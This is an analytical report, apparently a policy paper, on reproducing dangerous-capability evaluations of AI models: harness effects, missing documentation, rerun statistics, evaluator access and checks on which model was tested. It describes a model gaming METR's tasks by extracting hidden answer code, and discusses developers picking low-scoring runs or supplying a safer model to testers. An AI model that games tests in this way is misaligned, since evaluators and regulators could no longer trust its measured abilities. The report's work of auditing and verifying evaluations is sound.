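A model's score can depend heavily on the harness used to test it. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that a model must learn to play without instructions. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with one harness and 99.9 percent with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

The two harnesses differed mainly in how much information Astra could carry forward. ARC Prize's standard harness kept only the notes Astra wrote. The other used features that OpenAI had designed for its own models, which kept Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condensed long histories. With this harness, Astra scored 96.7 percent even when ARC Prize set its reasoning effort to "none", far above its best result with the standard one.

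OpenAI had found the same effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent.

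Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard harness and 99.9 percent with a different one. Both scores are correct, and ARC Prize labels both and publishes its testing code. But the opening of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement gives only the 99.9 percent figure and doesn't name the harness, so a team that repeated the test with the standard harness might wrongly accuse OpenAI of inflating its score. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the outlet was one of many that mistakenly compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, which came from the standard harness.

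A developer that wanted a low score on a test of dangerous abilities could get one by using a basic harness. Outsiders therefore need the harness code, or at least a description detailed enough to reproduce how it handles memory.

They also need a list of the tools the model could use. ARC Prize tried Astra in a third harness that let it run its own code, and the model wrote maze solvers and planning programs for individual games. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. In the cyber evaluation, a model with a program that scans networks for weaknesses might find passwords that it would otherwise miss.

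Time and token limits are easy to report, but developers can still get them wrong. (Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.) One passage of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 originally gave a limit of 1 million tokens, and Anthropic corrected it six days later to say there was no limit. A team following the first version would probably have stopped the model too early.

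Changing the units of a limit can also change an evaluation. When OpenAI rebuilt the ARC-AGI-3 harness, it limited the model's memory to 175,000 tokens instead of 175,000 characters. This made little difference because most of the text was game grids, in which each character is one token. In ordinary English a token averages about four characters, so the same change would give the model roughly four times as much memory.

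### Attempts, graders and human baselines

The score in the invented evaluation could be 31, 40 or 49 percent depending on how the developer combined its five attempts, so the record must state the rule it used. The record should also give the sampling settings, which control how the model chooses each token. The best known is temperature, which sets how random that choice is. At a very low temperature, five attempts at a task may be nearly identical, so the last four add almost nothing. At a higher temperature, the attempts vary more in approach, which can make it more likely that at least one succeeds.

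In a multiple-choice test, the tester can ask the model to write out its answer, or can read the probability that the model assigns to "A", "B" and so on. El Filali and Bedar note that the second method is easier to reproduce but may overstate a model's ability, because it rewards models that suit the test's format.

A program can check a password, but written answers such as laboratory plans need a grader, which is often another AI model. STREAM asks developers to name the grading model, describe any changes to it, give an example of its instructions and report whether they compared its grades with those of human experts. McCaslin and colleagues cite research in which automated graders recognised answers from their own model family and scored them more generously. An outside team could therefore collect the same answers as the developer and still get a different score by using a different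 grader.

Omitting the human baseline, which is people's performance on the same test, can make an evaluation's conclusion impossible to check, even though it doesn't affect the model's score. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's results on chemical and biological tests only with those of earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other publications. Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and may have matched them on the rest. The comparison favours the model on virology because the experts had taken the harder version of VCT. A record should therefore describe the test people took as well as their scores.

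### Excluded attempts and active safeguards

METR (2026) got three very different estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon from the same set of attempts. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

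| How METR treated the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None given; far outside the reliable range |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that mattered most, which partly explains the very wide interval. To reproduce even the first figure, an outside team would need METR's rule for identifying cheating and its verdict on every attempt. The team's own prompts could also change the result, since METR believes the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often models cheat.

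The same choice matters less in the cyber evaluation, because a simple average over 1,000 attempts depends much less on a few long tasks. If the model had cheated in 100 of its 400 successful attempts, perhaps by reading the password from the grader's files, the score would be 40 percent if those attempts counted as successes, 30 percent if they counted as failures and 33 percent if they were discarded. The developer should still report how it treated the cheating attempts, along with any crashes, refusals and faulty tasks it removed.

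The documentation has to state which safeguards were active and how often the model refused. Outsiders can't assume that a model will score higher without its safeguards. McCaslin and colleagues mention an OpenAI model that did better on two chemical and biological tests with its safeguards than without them. They suggest that the extra training that stops a model from refusing may also weaken its abilities.

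### A virology test from a 2026 system card

On 1 September 2026, Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. A system card is a public report that accompanies a model release. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on VCT. Human experts averaged 0.221, and Anthropic considers any score at or above that level notable. The table shows how much of the information needed to rerun the test appears in the card.

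| Item | Mark | What Anthropic discloses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model version | Partly stated | Several scores on this group of tests come from an earlier copy; it doesn't identify which |
| System prompt | Absent | Nothing |
| Task set | Partly stated | The test's name, makers and format, but not the number of questions or which version |
| Harness code | Partly stated | A recent update to the code, but not the code |
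| Tools | Absent | It mentions web search and research tools only for exercises with human participants |
| Token and time budgets | Absent | The code supports different effort settings, but it doesn't give the one it used |
| Attempts | Partly stated | The score is the average of all trials, but it doesn't say how many there were |
| Sampling settings | Absent | Nothing |
| Grader | Partly stated | Multiple choice, so no grading prompt is needed; no rule for partly correct answers |
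| Human baseline | Partly stated | The experts' average, but not their number or qualifications |
| Exclusions | Absent | Nothing about dropped questions or failed runs |
| Active safeguards | Partly stated | The earlier copy had its safeguards removed but still refused occasionally; no count for this test |

Anthropic therefore states seven of the twelve items in part and none in full. It notes that earlier system cards describe these tests in detail. An outside team could probably fill some gaps from those cards, but they wouldn't count under STREAM, which requires the information to be in the report itself.

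The documentation is also unclear about which copy of the model was tested. Anthropic states that it ran all the evaluations in that section on the final copy of Mythos 5.1, but elsewhere it explains that refusals were lowering the scores on VCT and similar tests, so it took several of those scores from an earlier copy without safeguards. A team that relied on the first statement might test the wrong copy.

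Anthropic is more open about the change to its code, which lets newer models use their thinking and effort settings. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 with the old code and 0.55 with the new code, while Claude Mythos 5 went from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order. Anthropic doesn't think these differences matter for its risk assessment, and that seems reasonable, because all four scores are more than double the experts' average. But if an outside team rebuilt the test and got 0.54 for Mythos 5.1, the team couldn't tell whether it had made a mistake or written code closer to Anthropic's old version.

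That team would still have confirmed the conclusion that matters, that the model beats the experts, even if its result fell 30 points short of Anthropic's. Another virology test in the card had a much smaller margin. Mythos 5.1 had to plan how to acquire a pathogen from start to finish, and it scored 0.81 against Anthropic's threshold of 0.80, so almost any unstated setting could have pushed the score below it. The result mattered little here because Anthropic already applies safeguards suited to a model that could help people with basic scientific training make known weapons. In general, though, regulators should demand the fullest records for scores close to a threshold.

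### How complete other records are

Other developers' reports have similar gaps. Reed and colleagues used STREAM to grade three reports from spring 2025, on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed available. For seven of the 23 criteria that applied, no report earned even partial credit. None gave an example question or full details of elicitation. OpenAI's report at least partly met 11 of 20 criteria for one test, while Google DeepMind's met no more than 5 of 19 for any test. All three reports came out before STREAM, so the developers couldn't have followed it. Reed and colleagues have the impression that reports have become more detailed over time.

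Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, did a much larger audit, using software to collect about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. They looked for the minimum information needed to rerun each test, including temperature and the token limit. Of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring method, 96.5 percent lacked at least one of these items. For tests of agents, the required details of the evaluation plan and its limits were always missing.

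Developers documented their tests even less thoroughly than outside organisations did. In the 180 cases where both had reported a result for the same model on the same benchmark, the outside organisations supplied an average of 16.6 percent of the basic settings and the developers supplied none.

These figures probably overstate the problem somewhat. The audit gathered many results from leaderboards and standardised databases, which may omit settings that a developer mentions only in an appendix. Most of the results also concern ordinary abilities, not dangerous ones. But the audit required only a minimum of detail. A record could pass without naming the hardware, for example, so Reuel and colleagues would count some results as reproducible that an outside team would still struggle to match.

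### Tests that no record can make repeatable

Some tests cannot be repeated even if the developer documents every setting, and the simplest case is a test whose questions are secret. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 covers a test with 33 private questions about biological weapons, some of them about specific steps in making one. An outside team could write its own 33 questions on the same subject, but that would be a new evaluation.

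The results of expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help from a model, depend heavily on who takes part. Anthropic asked experts to rate how much Mythos 5.1 helped them, from 0 to 4. Two chemistry experts considered it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third found it a very weak assistant and gave it 0. If Anthropic had recruited two people like the third, its report on chemical weapons might have been much more reassuring. A full record of the method wouldn't solve this, because the next panel would consist of different people.

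The same applies to exercises with small teams. In another test for the same system card, five teams, each pairing a biologist with an expert in using AI models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. The two teams with specialists in plant disease scored slightly higher overall, but the best of the other three beat one of them on every measure. With so few teams, replacing a single biologist could have changed the overall result.

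Larger trials reduce this problem but are very hard to repeat. A randomised trial published in February 2026 tested whether AI models from mid-2025 helped 153 novices with laboratory biology. To run it again, a regulator would need a laboratory, supervisors and another 153 novices, because the original participants now have experience. Even with an identical protocol, the second result could differ noticeably by chance.

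The regulator might also have lost access to the models. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) argues that independent replication requires stable access to a model even after a newer version replaces it. The EU's code of practice requires signatories to keep certain records for ten years, which is probably longer than most of the models described in them will be available.

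Graders can also become unavailable. If a developer uses another company's model to grade written answers, that company may update or withdraw it. Improving the grader is also a problem, because later scores can't be compared with earlier ones. Anthropic doubts the automatic grading in a test that asks models to design DNA fragments that get past gene synthesis companies' screening systems. The grader may reject valid designs and pass some that wouldn't produce a working virus. Anthropic plans to drop the test from future system cards.

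In most of these cases, regulators could still repeat part of the work if the developer kept the raw material. A new grader could rescore the model's original answers even if the model was no longer available. A second panel of chemists could read the red-teaming conversations and rate the same plans. They wouldn't learn what they could have got out of the model themselves, but they could show whether the score of 0 reflected harsh grading or an unproductive session. Statisticians could reanalyse the data from a human trial without recruiting anyone.

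### What developers can reasonably withhold

Developers have three main reasons for not publishing everything. First, a description of how engineers got round a model's refusals could help an attacker do the same, and a good set of questions about biological weapons may itself contain dangerous information. Second, publication can ruin a test. If the questions end up in later models' training data, those models may memorise the answers, and their scores will overstate their ability. Third, a harness that took months to build may be valuable to competitors.

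These arguments justify some secrecy, but few of the gaps in the virology example. It's hard to see how an attacker could use the number of questions, the number of trials or the temperature. As Reed and colleagues point out, a single example question carries little risk of spoiling the test. The developer can also black out the name of a pathogen. Anthropic would have a better case for withholding the system prompt and the harness code, which are more sensitive.

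Sensitive details can go to a regulator or another trusted body instead of the public. STREAM allows this without penalty if the developer confirms that it shared them and the recipient provides a statement about them for the published report. Under the EU's code of practice, signatories already send nearly unredacted reports to the AI Office. New York's repealed replication clause also required a record detailed enough to repeat the tests, without making that record public.

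Sharing tests with a regulator that doesn't train AI models is unlikely to spoil them. Misuse and leaked trade secrets are more serious concerns, because a regulator that held every developer's hacking tasks and weapons questions would be an attractive target for thieves. Charnock and colleagues suggest precautions from other industries, such as on-site reading rooms, accounts that expire automatically and logs of who opened which file. These could let a regulator inspect the most dangerous material without keeping a copy.

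But a statement from a trusted body may give the public very little information. A regulator might confirm that it received the elicitation details, that they followed good practice, or that its own staff used them to repeat the test. Only the last would show the public that the record was complete. The AI Office could check whether it is complete by giving the full record and the version of the model that was tested to staff who had never spoken to the developer's engineers. It could then publish their score and a list of everything they had to guess, without revealing any test questions.

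## Deciding whether a rerun contradicts the reported result

A rerun rarely gives exactly the developer's score, even when neither side has made a mistake. The checker must decide whether the difference is larger than chance would produce, and then whether it matters for safety.

### Why two correct runs differ

Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so the same model can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured this effect on the 500 programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified. It tested three open models with two harnesses and two temperature settings, running each combination ten times. The best and worst scores for the same combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points.

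The scores varied even at a temperature of zero, which should make a model pick the likeliest token every time. Rounding errors and the way servers batch requests can change a token, and one changed token can change everything after it. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, the model began with the same 93 tokens. In one run it then wrote "Let me search", looked in a single file and put its fix in the wrong place. In the other it wrote "Let me check", searched the whole directory and solved the task. None of the three models was at the frontier, so the exact range may not apply to the models that regulators worry about most.

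The choice of tasks also adds chance variation. The 200 tasks in the invented cyber evaluation are a sample of all the hacking tasks the developer could have written, and another 200 would give a somewhat different score. Changing the harness or the model can move a score much further than either kind of chance, and the formulas below don't account for these changes.

### Calculating whether chance could explain the gap

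Suppose a checker reruns the cyber evaluation and gets 30 percent instead of 40. To keep the arithmetic simple, take only the first attempt at each task, which gives the developer 80 successes in 200 and the checker 60. The standard error is the typical distance between a measured score and the score the model would get on an unlimited supply of similar tasks. For a success rate p on n tasks, it is

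√(p(1 − p)/n).

That comes to 3.5 points for the developer's score and 3.2 for the checker's. The standard error of the difference between the two rates is

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂),

or about 4.7 points. Dividing the 10-point gap by 4.7 gives a z of about 2.1. By convention, analysts treat a z above 1.96 as evidence of a real difference, because chance alone produces a gap that large only about 5 percent of the time. This gap just qualifies.

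But this calculation treats the runs as if they had used separate sets of tasks. They used the same ones, and a task that was hard in the first run was probably hard in the second. With item-level results, the checker can compare the runs task by task. Suppose 30 tasks succeeded only in the developer's run, 10 succeeded only in the rerun, and the other 160 came out the same way both times. If b and c stand for the 30 and the 10, the paired standard error is

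√(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n,

or about 3.1 points, which gives a z of about 3.2. Chance would produce a gap that large only about 0.1 percent of the time. The table also shows the same percentages on a test with 40 tasks.

| What the checker has | Standard error of the difference | z |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 200 tasks, overall scores only | 4.7 points | 2.1 |
| 200 tasks, item-level results | 3.1 points | 3.2 |
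| 40 tasks, overall scores only | 10.6 points | 0.9 |
| 40 tasks, item-level results | 6.9 points | 1.5 |

Regulators should therefore routinely demand item-level results, which make the comparison more sensitive and show where the runs differ. If 20 of the 30 lost tasks used the same kind of practice computer, that computer probably failed to start properly in the rerun, which the two averages would not reveal.

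A z of 0.9 doesn't confirm the developer's score either, because with only the overall scores on 40 tasks, the 95 percent interval for the difference runs from a rise of about 11 points to a fall of about 31. To claim that two results agree, a checker should decide in advance how large a difference still counts as agreement, and show that the whole interval fits inside that limit. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses limits of this kind, along with a null test that compares two samples from the same model, where the true difference is zero. A regulator could run a null test by doing its rerun twice. If the two runs differ by 8 points, a 10-point gap from the developer's score is weak evidence against that score.

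Regulators that check many evaluations will get false alarms. If the AI Office reran 20 honestly reported evaluations and used the 5 percent convention, it would have a 64 percent chance of finding at least one apparent contradiction. A regulator that gets a z of 2.1 therefore has good reason to run the test again before accusing anyone.

### Repeated attempts and related tasks

The invented evaluation has five attempts per task, so it is tempting to set n to 1,000, which gives the 40 percent score a standard error of only 1.5 points. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains why this is wrong. Miller, who works at Anthropic, points out that several answers to the same question aren't independent. He splits the variance (the square of the standard error) into a part that comes from the choice of questions and a part that comes from the model's randomness. With K attempts at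 each of n tasks, it is

(variance between tasks + average variance within a task/K)/n.

More attempts per task shrink only the second part, the variance within tasks. In the invented evaluation, the model always solves 60 tasks, solves 40 about half the time and never solves the other 100. The variance between tasks is then 0.19, and the variance within a task averages 0.05. With five attempts per task, the standard error is 3.2 points, about twice the figure obtained by treating every attempt as independent and only slightly below the 3.5 points from a single attempt. Even unlimited attempts would leave it at 3.1 points.

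The right standard error depends on what the checker wants to know. If she reruns the same 200 tasks, the choice of tasks affects both scores equally and cancels out, leaving only the model's randomness. With all 1,000 attempts in each run, the standard error of the difference is then about 1 point, so even a drop from 40 to 37 percent would need an explanation. If the regulator instead wrote 200 new tasks of the same kind, the standard error would be about 4.5 points, and a score of 37 percent would be unremarkable.

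Tasks can also be related. Suppose the developer built its 200 tasks on 20 practice networks, ten on each. If the model solves all ten whenever it gets into a network and none otherwise, the evaluation contains only 20 independent tests. The standard error of the difference between the overall scores then rises from 4.7 points to 15.

Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error, which is larger when results within each group are more strongly correlated. Using data from Anthropic's models, he found that it was about three times the ordinary standard error on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, but only 1.1 times on RACE-H, another reading test. A checker therefore can't apply a fixed correction, and needs the developer to say which tasks share a network, a file or a piece of code.

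*A Calibrated Instrument* cites a 2026 finding by Messing that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40 to 60 percent too small. If the paired standard error of 3.1 points were half its true size, correcting it would lower z from 3.2 to 1.6, and the apparent contradiction would disappear. Regulators can avoid this error without new research. *evalci* (2026) presents standalone software for these calculations and notes that every method in it is decades old.

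Small differences still take many runs to detect. At the typical level of variation that Bjarnason and colleagues measured, confirming a 2-point difference takes about nine full runs on each side, and confirming a 1-point difference takes about 36.

### Ten attempts at a network attack

Some of the most important safety tests have very few attempts. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a simulated attack on a company network called "The Last Ones", which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, an early checkpoint of Anthropic's model finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer checkpoint finished it in 6 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

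The success rate doubled, but chance could easily explain that. The standard error formulas are unreliable for samples this small, so a checker should use Fisher's exact test. By that test, if nine successes fell at random among the 20 attempts, they would split at least as unevenly as 3 and 6 about 37 percent of the time.

The newer checkpoint was probably better, though. It also finished a second simulated attack, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, while the earlier one had never finished it. That result is weak evidence by itself, since a model that succeeds 20 percent of the time will fail ten attempts in a row about 11 percent of the time. But Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, calls the later version "much stronger" and says some of the disagreement about Mythos arose because people had tested different versions.

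AISI would need about 40 attempts with each checkpoint to have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing a true success rate of 30 percent from one of 60 percent. It allows up to 100 million tokens per attempt, so each checkpoint could use up to 4 billion. Comparing how far each attempt got would also improve the test, and would take fewer tokens. The early Mythos checkpoint completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. An attempt that stops at step 31 and one that stops at step 2 both count as failures, but step counts distinguish them.

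Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, while AISI's later post gives 3 of 10 without explaining the change. AISI may have rerun the test or regraded an attempt, but a difference of one success in ten attempts is far too small to support any conclusion about the model.

Small samples also make selective reporting more effective. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns against choosing the best run after seeing the results. In a dangerous-capability test, a developer may be tempted to choose the worst run instead, because a low score makes the model look safer. If a model's true success rate is 50 percent and its developer does three runs of ten attempts each, the lowest of the three scores will average about 37 percent.

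### The dispute over o3's FrontierMath score

The best-known dispute of this kind concerned the score of OpenAI's o3 model on FrontierMath, a set of very hard unpublished mathematics problems developed by Epoch AI. On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had scored 25.2 percent. The Decoder gives the previous best score as 2.0 percent. According to Candid.Technology, OpenAI's Mark Chen said that o3 got over 25 percent in "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that OpenAI had let the model use an unusually large amount of computation to produce its answers.

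Doubts about o3's FrontierMath score began before anyone could test the model, because OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and its contract had stopped Epoch AI from disclosing this until o3 was announced. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI owns the 300 questions it commissioned and can see the problems and solutions for all but 50 of them. If o3 had scored much higher on the questions OpenAI could see than on those 50, that would have suggested that the access had helped.

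OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025. Two days later, Epoch AI published its own results, in which the model solved only about 10 percent of the problems (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*). Chance can't account for the gap between this and OpenAI's reported result. If OpenAI used the 180 problems in the November 2024 version and Epoch AI used the 290 in its February 2025 version, the gap is about 4.1 standard errors.

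Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* mentions the difference in problem sets as a possible explanation for the drop, but it can probably explain only part of it. A score of 25.2 percent on 180 problems means about 45 correct answers. If the larger set contained all 180, a model that solved the same 45 and no others would still have scored about 16 percent.

A change in the model explains more of the discrepancy. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was a different model from the December preview, was tuned for chat and products, and had less computation available. On ARC Prize's own puzzles, the preview scored 76 percent at its lower compute setting, while the released o3 scored 53 percent at medium effort. Some of that drop may have occurred because OpenAI had trained the preview on 75 percent of the puzzle dataset.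 OpenAI explained that it had "tuned for speed" the version it released, according to Gülen's *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”* (2025).

Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, pointed out that OpenAI had announced two scores for o3, one of at most 10 percent and one of at least 25 percent. Epoch AI's result roughly matched the lower score, but most people had remembered the higher one. Glazer didn't know how OpenAI had obtained the higher score, but suggested it might have used extra computation, tools, or a majority vote among many answers. The smaller o3-mini showed a similar gap, scoring 32 percent with a Python tool in OpenAI's test, according to *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, and 11 percent in Epoch AI's.

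The evidence therefore suggests that the reported score came from a different model with more computation, and was not invented. But no outsider appears to have reproduced the 25.2 percent, and it is still unclear how it was calculated. No whole number of correct answers out of 180 gives that figure, so it may be an average over several attempts or come from a different number of problems. Item-level results would have shown which.

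Both sides also used a flawed test. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a new version that addressed errors in 42 percent of the problems. Scores rose across the board, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), so the original figures probably understated what o3 could do.

### When a discrepancy matters for safety

A clear statistical contradiction can be unimportant for safety. In the invented evaluation, the developer adds safeguards at a score of 60 percent, so scores of 40 and 30 percent lead to the same decision, however large z is. The regulator may still want an explanation, because whatever caused the gap could also affect other tests.

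A difference that is not statistically significant can still put two scores on opposite sides of a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 60 percent, the developer reports 57 percent on 200 tasks and the checker gets 62. If only the overall scores are compared, z is about 1, so the results are compatible. The real problem is the developer's original decision, because the 95 percent interval around its score ran from about 50 to 64 percent and so it never had good evidence that the model was below 60. Developers should compare the upper end of the interval with the threshold, particularly when the test has few tasks.

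In a test of dangerous abilities, a higher rerun score is usually more worrying than a lower one. If the checker gets 62 percent where the developer got 40, and the transcripts show no cheating or leaked answers, she has shown that the model can do more than the developer thought. The developer can't refute this by showing that its own run was honest. If she gets 30 percent, she may have used worse prompts or a lower token limit, and the developer's 40 percent remains the better guide to the danger. AISI says results under its usual limit of 2.5 million tokens per task understate what models can do.

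In the o3 dispute, by contrast, critics suspected the company of exaggerating because a high mathematics score is good publicity. A high score on a safeguard test also makes a developer look good, so a rerun is alarming if it produces a lower score. An example would be a checker finding that a model refuses 90 percent of harmful requests when the developer reported 99 percent.

### An order of enquiry

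Once a gap looks real, the regulator should ask the developer to preserve the tested copy of the model, the harness and the logs. It can then work through the possible causes, starting with the innocent ones, which are usually easier to check.

1. Confirm that both sides mean the same published figure and the same scoring rule. Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra gave a rival model's score as 87.8 percent, then 78 percent about three hours later, and 83 percent the next day.
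2. Test whether chance could explain the gap, using item-level results and a second rerun.
3. Look for mistakes in the rerun, especially missing answers. When ARC Prize ran o3 at high effort, only 37 of 100 tasks returned an answer. The model got 82 percent of those right, but its score would be about 30 percent if the missing ones counted as failures.
4. Check whether the tasks or the grader have changed. In January 2026 Epoch AI found a fault in the grader for one FrontierMath problem and had to correct several models' scores.
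5. Compare the harness, the tools and the computing budget.
6. Confirm that both sides tested the same copy of the model.
7. Ask whether the developer carelessly left a setting or a failed attempt out of the record.
8. Ask for every run, including abandoned ones, to see whether the developer picked a convenient score.
9. Investigate whether anyone altered the results, or knowingly gave the checker a different model.

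The regulator can do most of the first six steps with files and computing power. The last three concern what people did and knew, which a rerun alone can't establish.

A pattern across several evaluations can help with those steps. If honest errors are equally likely to raise or lower a score, the chance that ten out of ten reruns show more danger than the developer reported is about one in a thousand. But the checker's engineers may be better at drawing out a model's abilities, which would raise all ten scores. To rule that out, the regulator could rerun the tests with the developer's exact harness and prompts. If the scores were still higher, the regulator would have a strong reason to ask for the abandoned runs.

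## Model access and proof that the right model was tested

A checker who reruns an evaluation needs enough access to repeat what the developer did. The checker also needs evidence that the model tested is the one in the developer's record, or the one the public uses.

### What each kind of access can test

| Access | Developer claims it lets a checker test | What it leaves untested |
| --- | --- | --- |
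| Public service | The released product refuses harmful requests | The model's ability without its safeguards |
| Earlier checkpoints and versions without safeguards | The reported capability scores, and how much the safeguards reduce the danger | Whether further training would bring out more ability |
| Reasoning traces (what the model writes before it answers) | A low score reflects a lack of ability, not refusals or apparent underperformance | Whether the written reasoning matches what drives the model's choices |
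| Fine-tuning (further training on the checker's own examples) | The model would stay below a threshold even if a misuser trained it further | Hidden behaviour that those examples don't bring out |
| Internal activations (the numbers a model computes as it works) | The model has no concealed abilities or deceptive tendencies | Whether the company follows its own safety procedures |
| Weights | All of the above, on the checker's own computers | How the developer trained the model |
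| Training data and records | The developer excluded dangerous material, or did little training after the test | What the model learned anyway |

The January 2026 taxonomy by Charnock and colleagues sorts most of this access into three levels, which also cover information and time. At Access Level 1, evaluators have black-box access: they can send prompts and read outputs but can't look inside the model. They also get versions without safety training, checkpoints, reasoning traces and a way to switch off the filters, for at least 20 business days. Access Level 2 adds fine-tuning, token probabilities and a detailed description of the company's own evaluation methods. Access Level 3 adds activations, the company's full evaluation reports and transcripts, and more time.

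These levels suit a new evaluation better than a check of an old one. To rerun the hypothetical cyber evaluation, a regulator would need the copy without refusal training, which comes with Level 1, and the 1,000 transcripts, which come only with Level 3. It would have little need for activations. Charnock and colleagues note that companies don't have to offer the same level of access to the model and to information, so the regulator could ask for simple access to the model and full access to the record.

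A regulator should list the items it wants, because the usual labels for access are ambiguous. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts reasoning traces as "gray-box" access and puts model versions without safeguards in a separate category, while Charnock and colleagues treat both as black-box. A developer that promises black-box access could therefore mean to include both or neither.

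Deeper access can also save work. Suppose a model has a 70 percent chance of picking the right answer to a multiple-choice virology question. A checker who can see token probabilities may be able to read that figure from a single response. Without those probabilities, she could ask the question 100 times and still have a standard error of about 5 percentage points. Token probabilities would help much less in the cyber evaluation, where each attempt is a series of up to 100 commands and no single probability gives the chance of success.

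### When a test measures the safeguards

Suppose the checker can't get the developer's test copy, so she runs the 200 cyber tasks through an ordinary paid account. The model refuses 175 of them, attempts 25 and solves 10. It scores 5 percent, while the developer reported 40. The model did solve 40 percent of the tasks it attempted, but that doesn't confirm the developer's figure, because the refused tasks may be easier or harder.

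The checker has learned that the safeguards stop most requests of this kind when nobody tries to get round them, but very little about what the model could do for someone who finds a jailbreak or steals the weights and trains the refusals away. Public accounts also have rate limits, which may prevent her from running enough attempts for a reliable score.

Regulators should therefore ask for results both with and without safeguards. If the copy without safeguards had scored 65 percent, above the developer's threshold of 60, the case for releasing the model would depend on the safeguards, and the regulator would need to test them next. Charnock and colleagues cite research warning that reporting only the score with safeguards can make a model look less dangerous than it would be after a jailbreak.

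### What outside evaluators have received

Most evaluators have had less access than Access Level 1 includes. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, although under the EU's code of practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no company that had given evaluators more than 20 business days. They also report that OpenAI assured METR that METR's findings didn't contradict the company's internal results. Such an assurance is useful, but the evaluator can't check it.

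Brundage and colleagues found that evaluators rarely, if ever, received training data, model internals or even basic documentation of how the company had trained the model. They also listed practical obstacles, such as very low rate limits and software faults that appear only after hours of testing. Companies often declined to promise that they wouldn't train on the evaluators' questions.

Some of this is already out of date. Four companies gave METR reasoning traces from their most capable internal models in early 2026, and METR has had employee-like access at Anthropic since October. Access to the inside of closed models still seems rare. Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods, which use a model's full internals, on a closed model. Trask, Messing and colleagues write in *Double Blind Evals* (2026) that many evaluators receive weights for certain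 high-stakes tests, but that these tend to be people with close ties to the developer, such as its employees. Goodfire's study of models' internal workings at OpenAI may become an exception.

### Checking that the model is the same

Providers can change a model without changing its name. According to Brundage and colleagues, providers have updated models while evaluators were testing them. Some providers also switch without notice to a weaker model when their servers are overloaded, or to a quantised one, whose weights are rounded to save computing power. A developer could deliberately give the regulator a safer model than it gives its customers, much as Volkswagen used software that recognised emissions tests and cut emissions during them.

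The simplest evidence of a model's identity is a version identifier, such as a name followed by a date. It catches honest mistakes, such as the developer's staff connecting the checker to last month's model. But the provider writes the identifier and can leave it unchanged while replacing the weights, the system prompt or the filters.

A cryptographic hash is much harder to fake. It is a short string calculated from a file, and changing even one of a model's billions of weights produces a different string. If the developer had sent the AI Office a hash of its test copy on the day of the cyber evaluation, the office could later calculate the hash of the copy it received and check whether the two hashes matched. A hash supplied only after a dispute begins proves much less, because the developer could calculate it from any copy.

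Even an early hash doesn't show which model the public is using, since a company can hash one file and load another. To check, someone would have to calculate the hash on the machines that answer customers' requests. A mismatch wouldn't necessarily mean the company had switched models, because a quantised copy has a different hash even if it behaves almost identically. Two services with the same weights can also behave very differently if their system prompts or filters differ.

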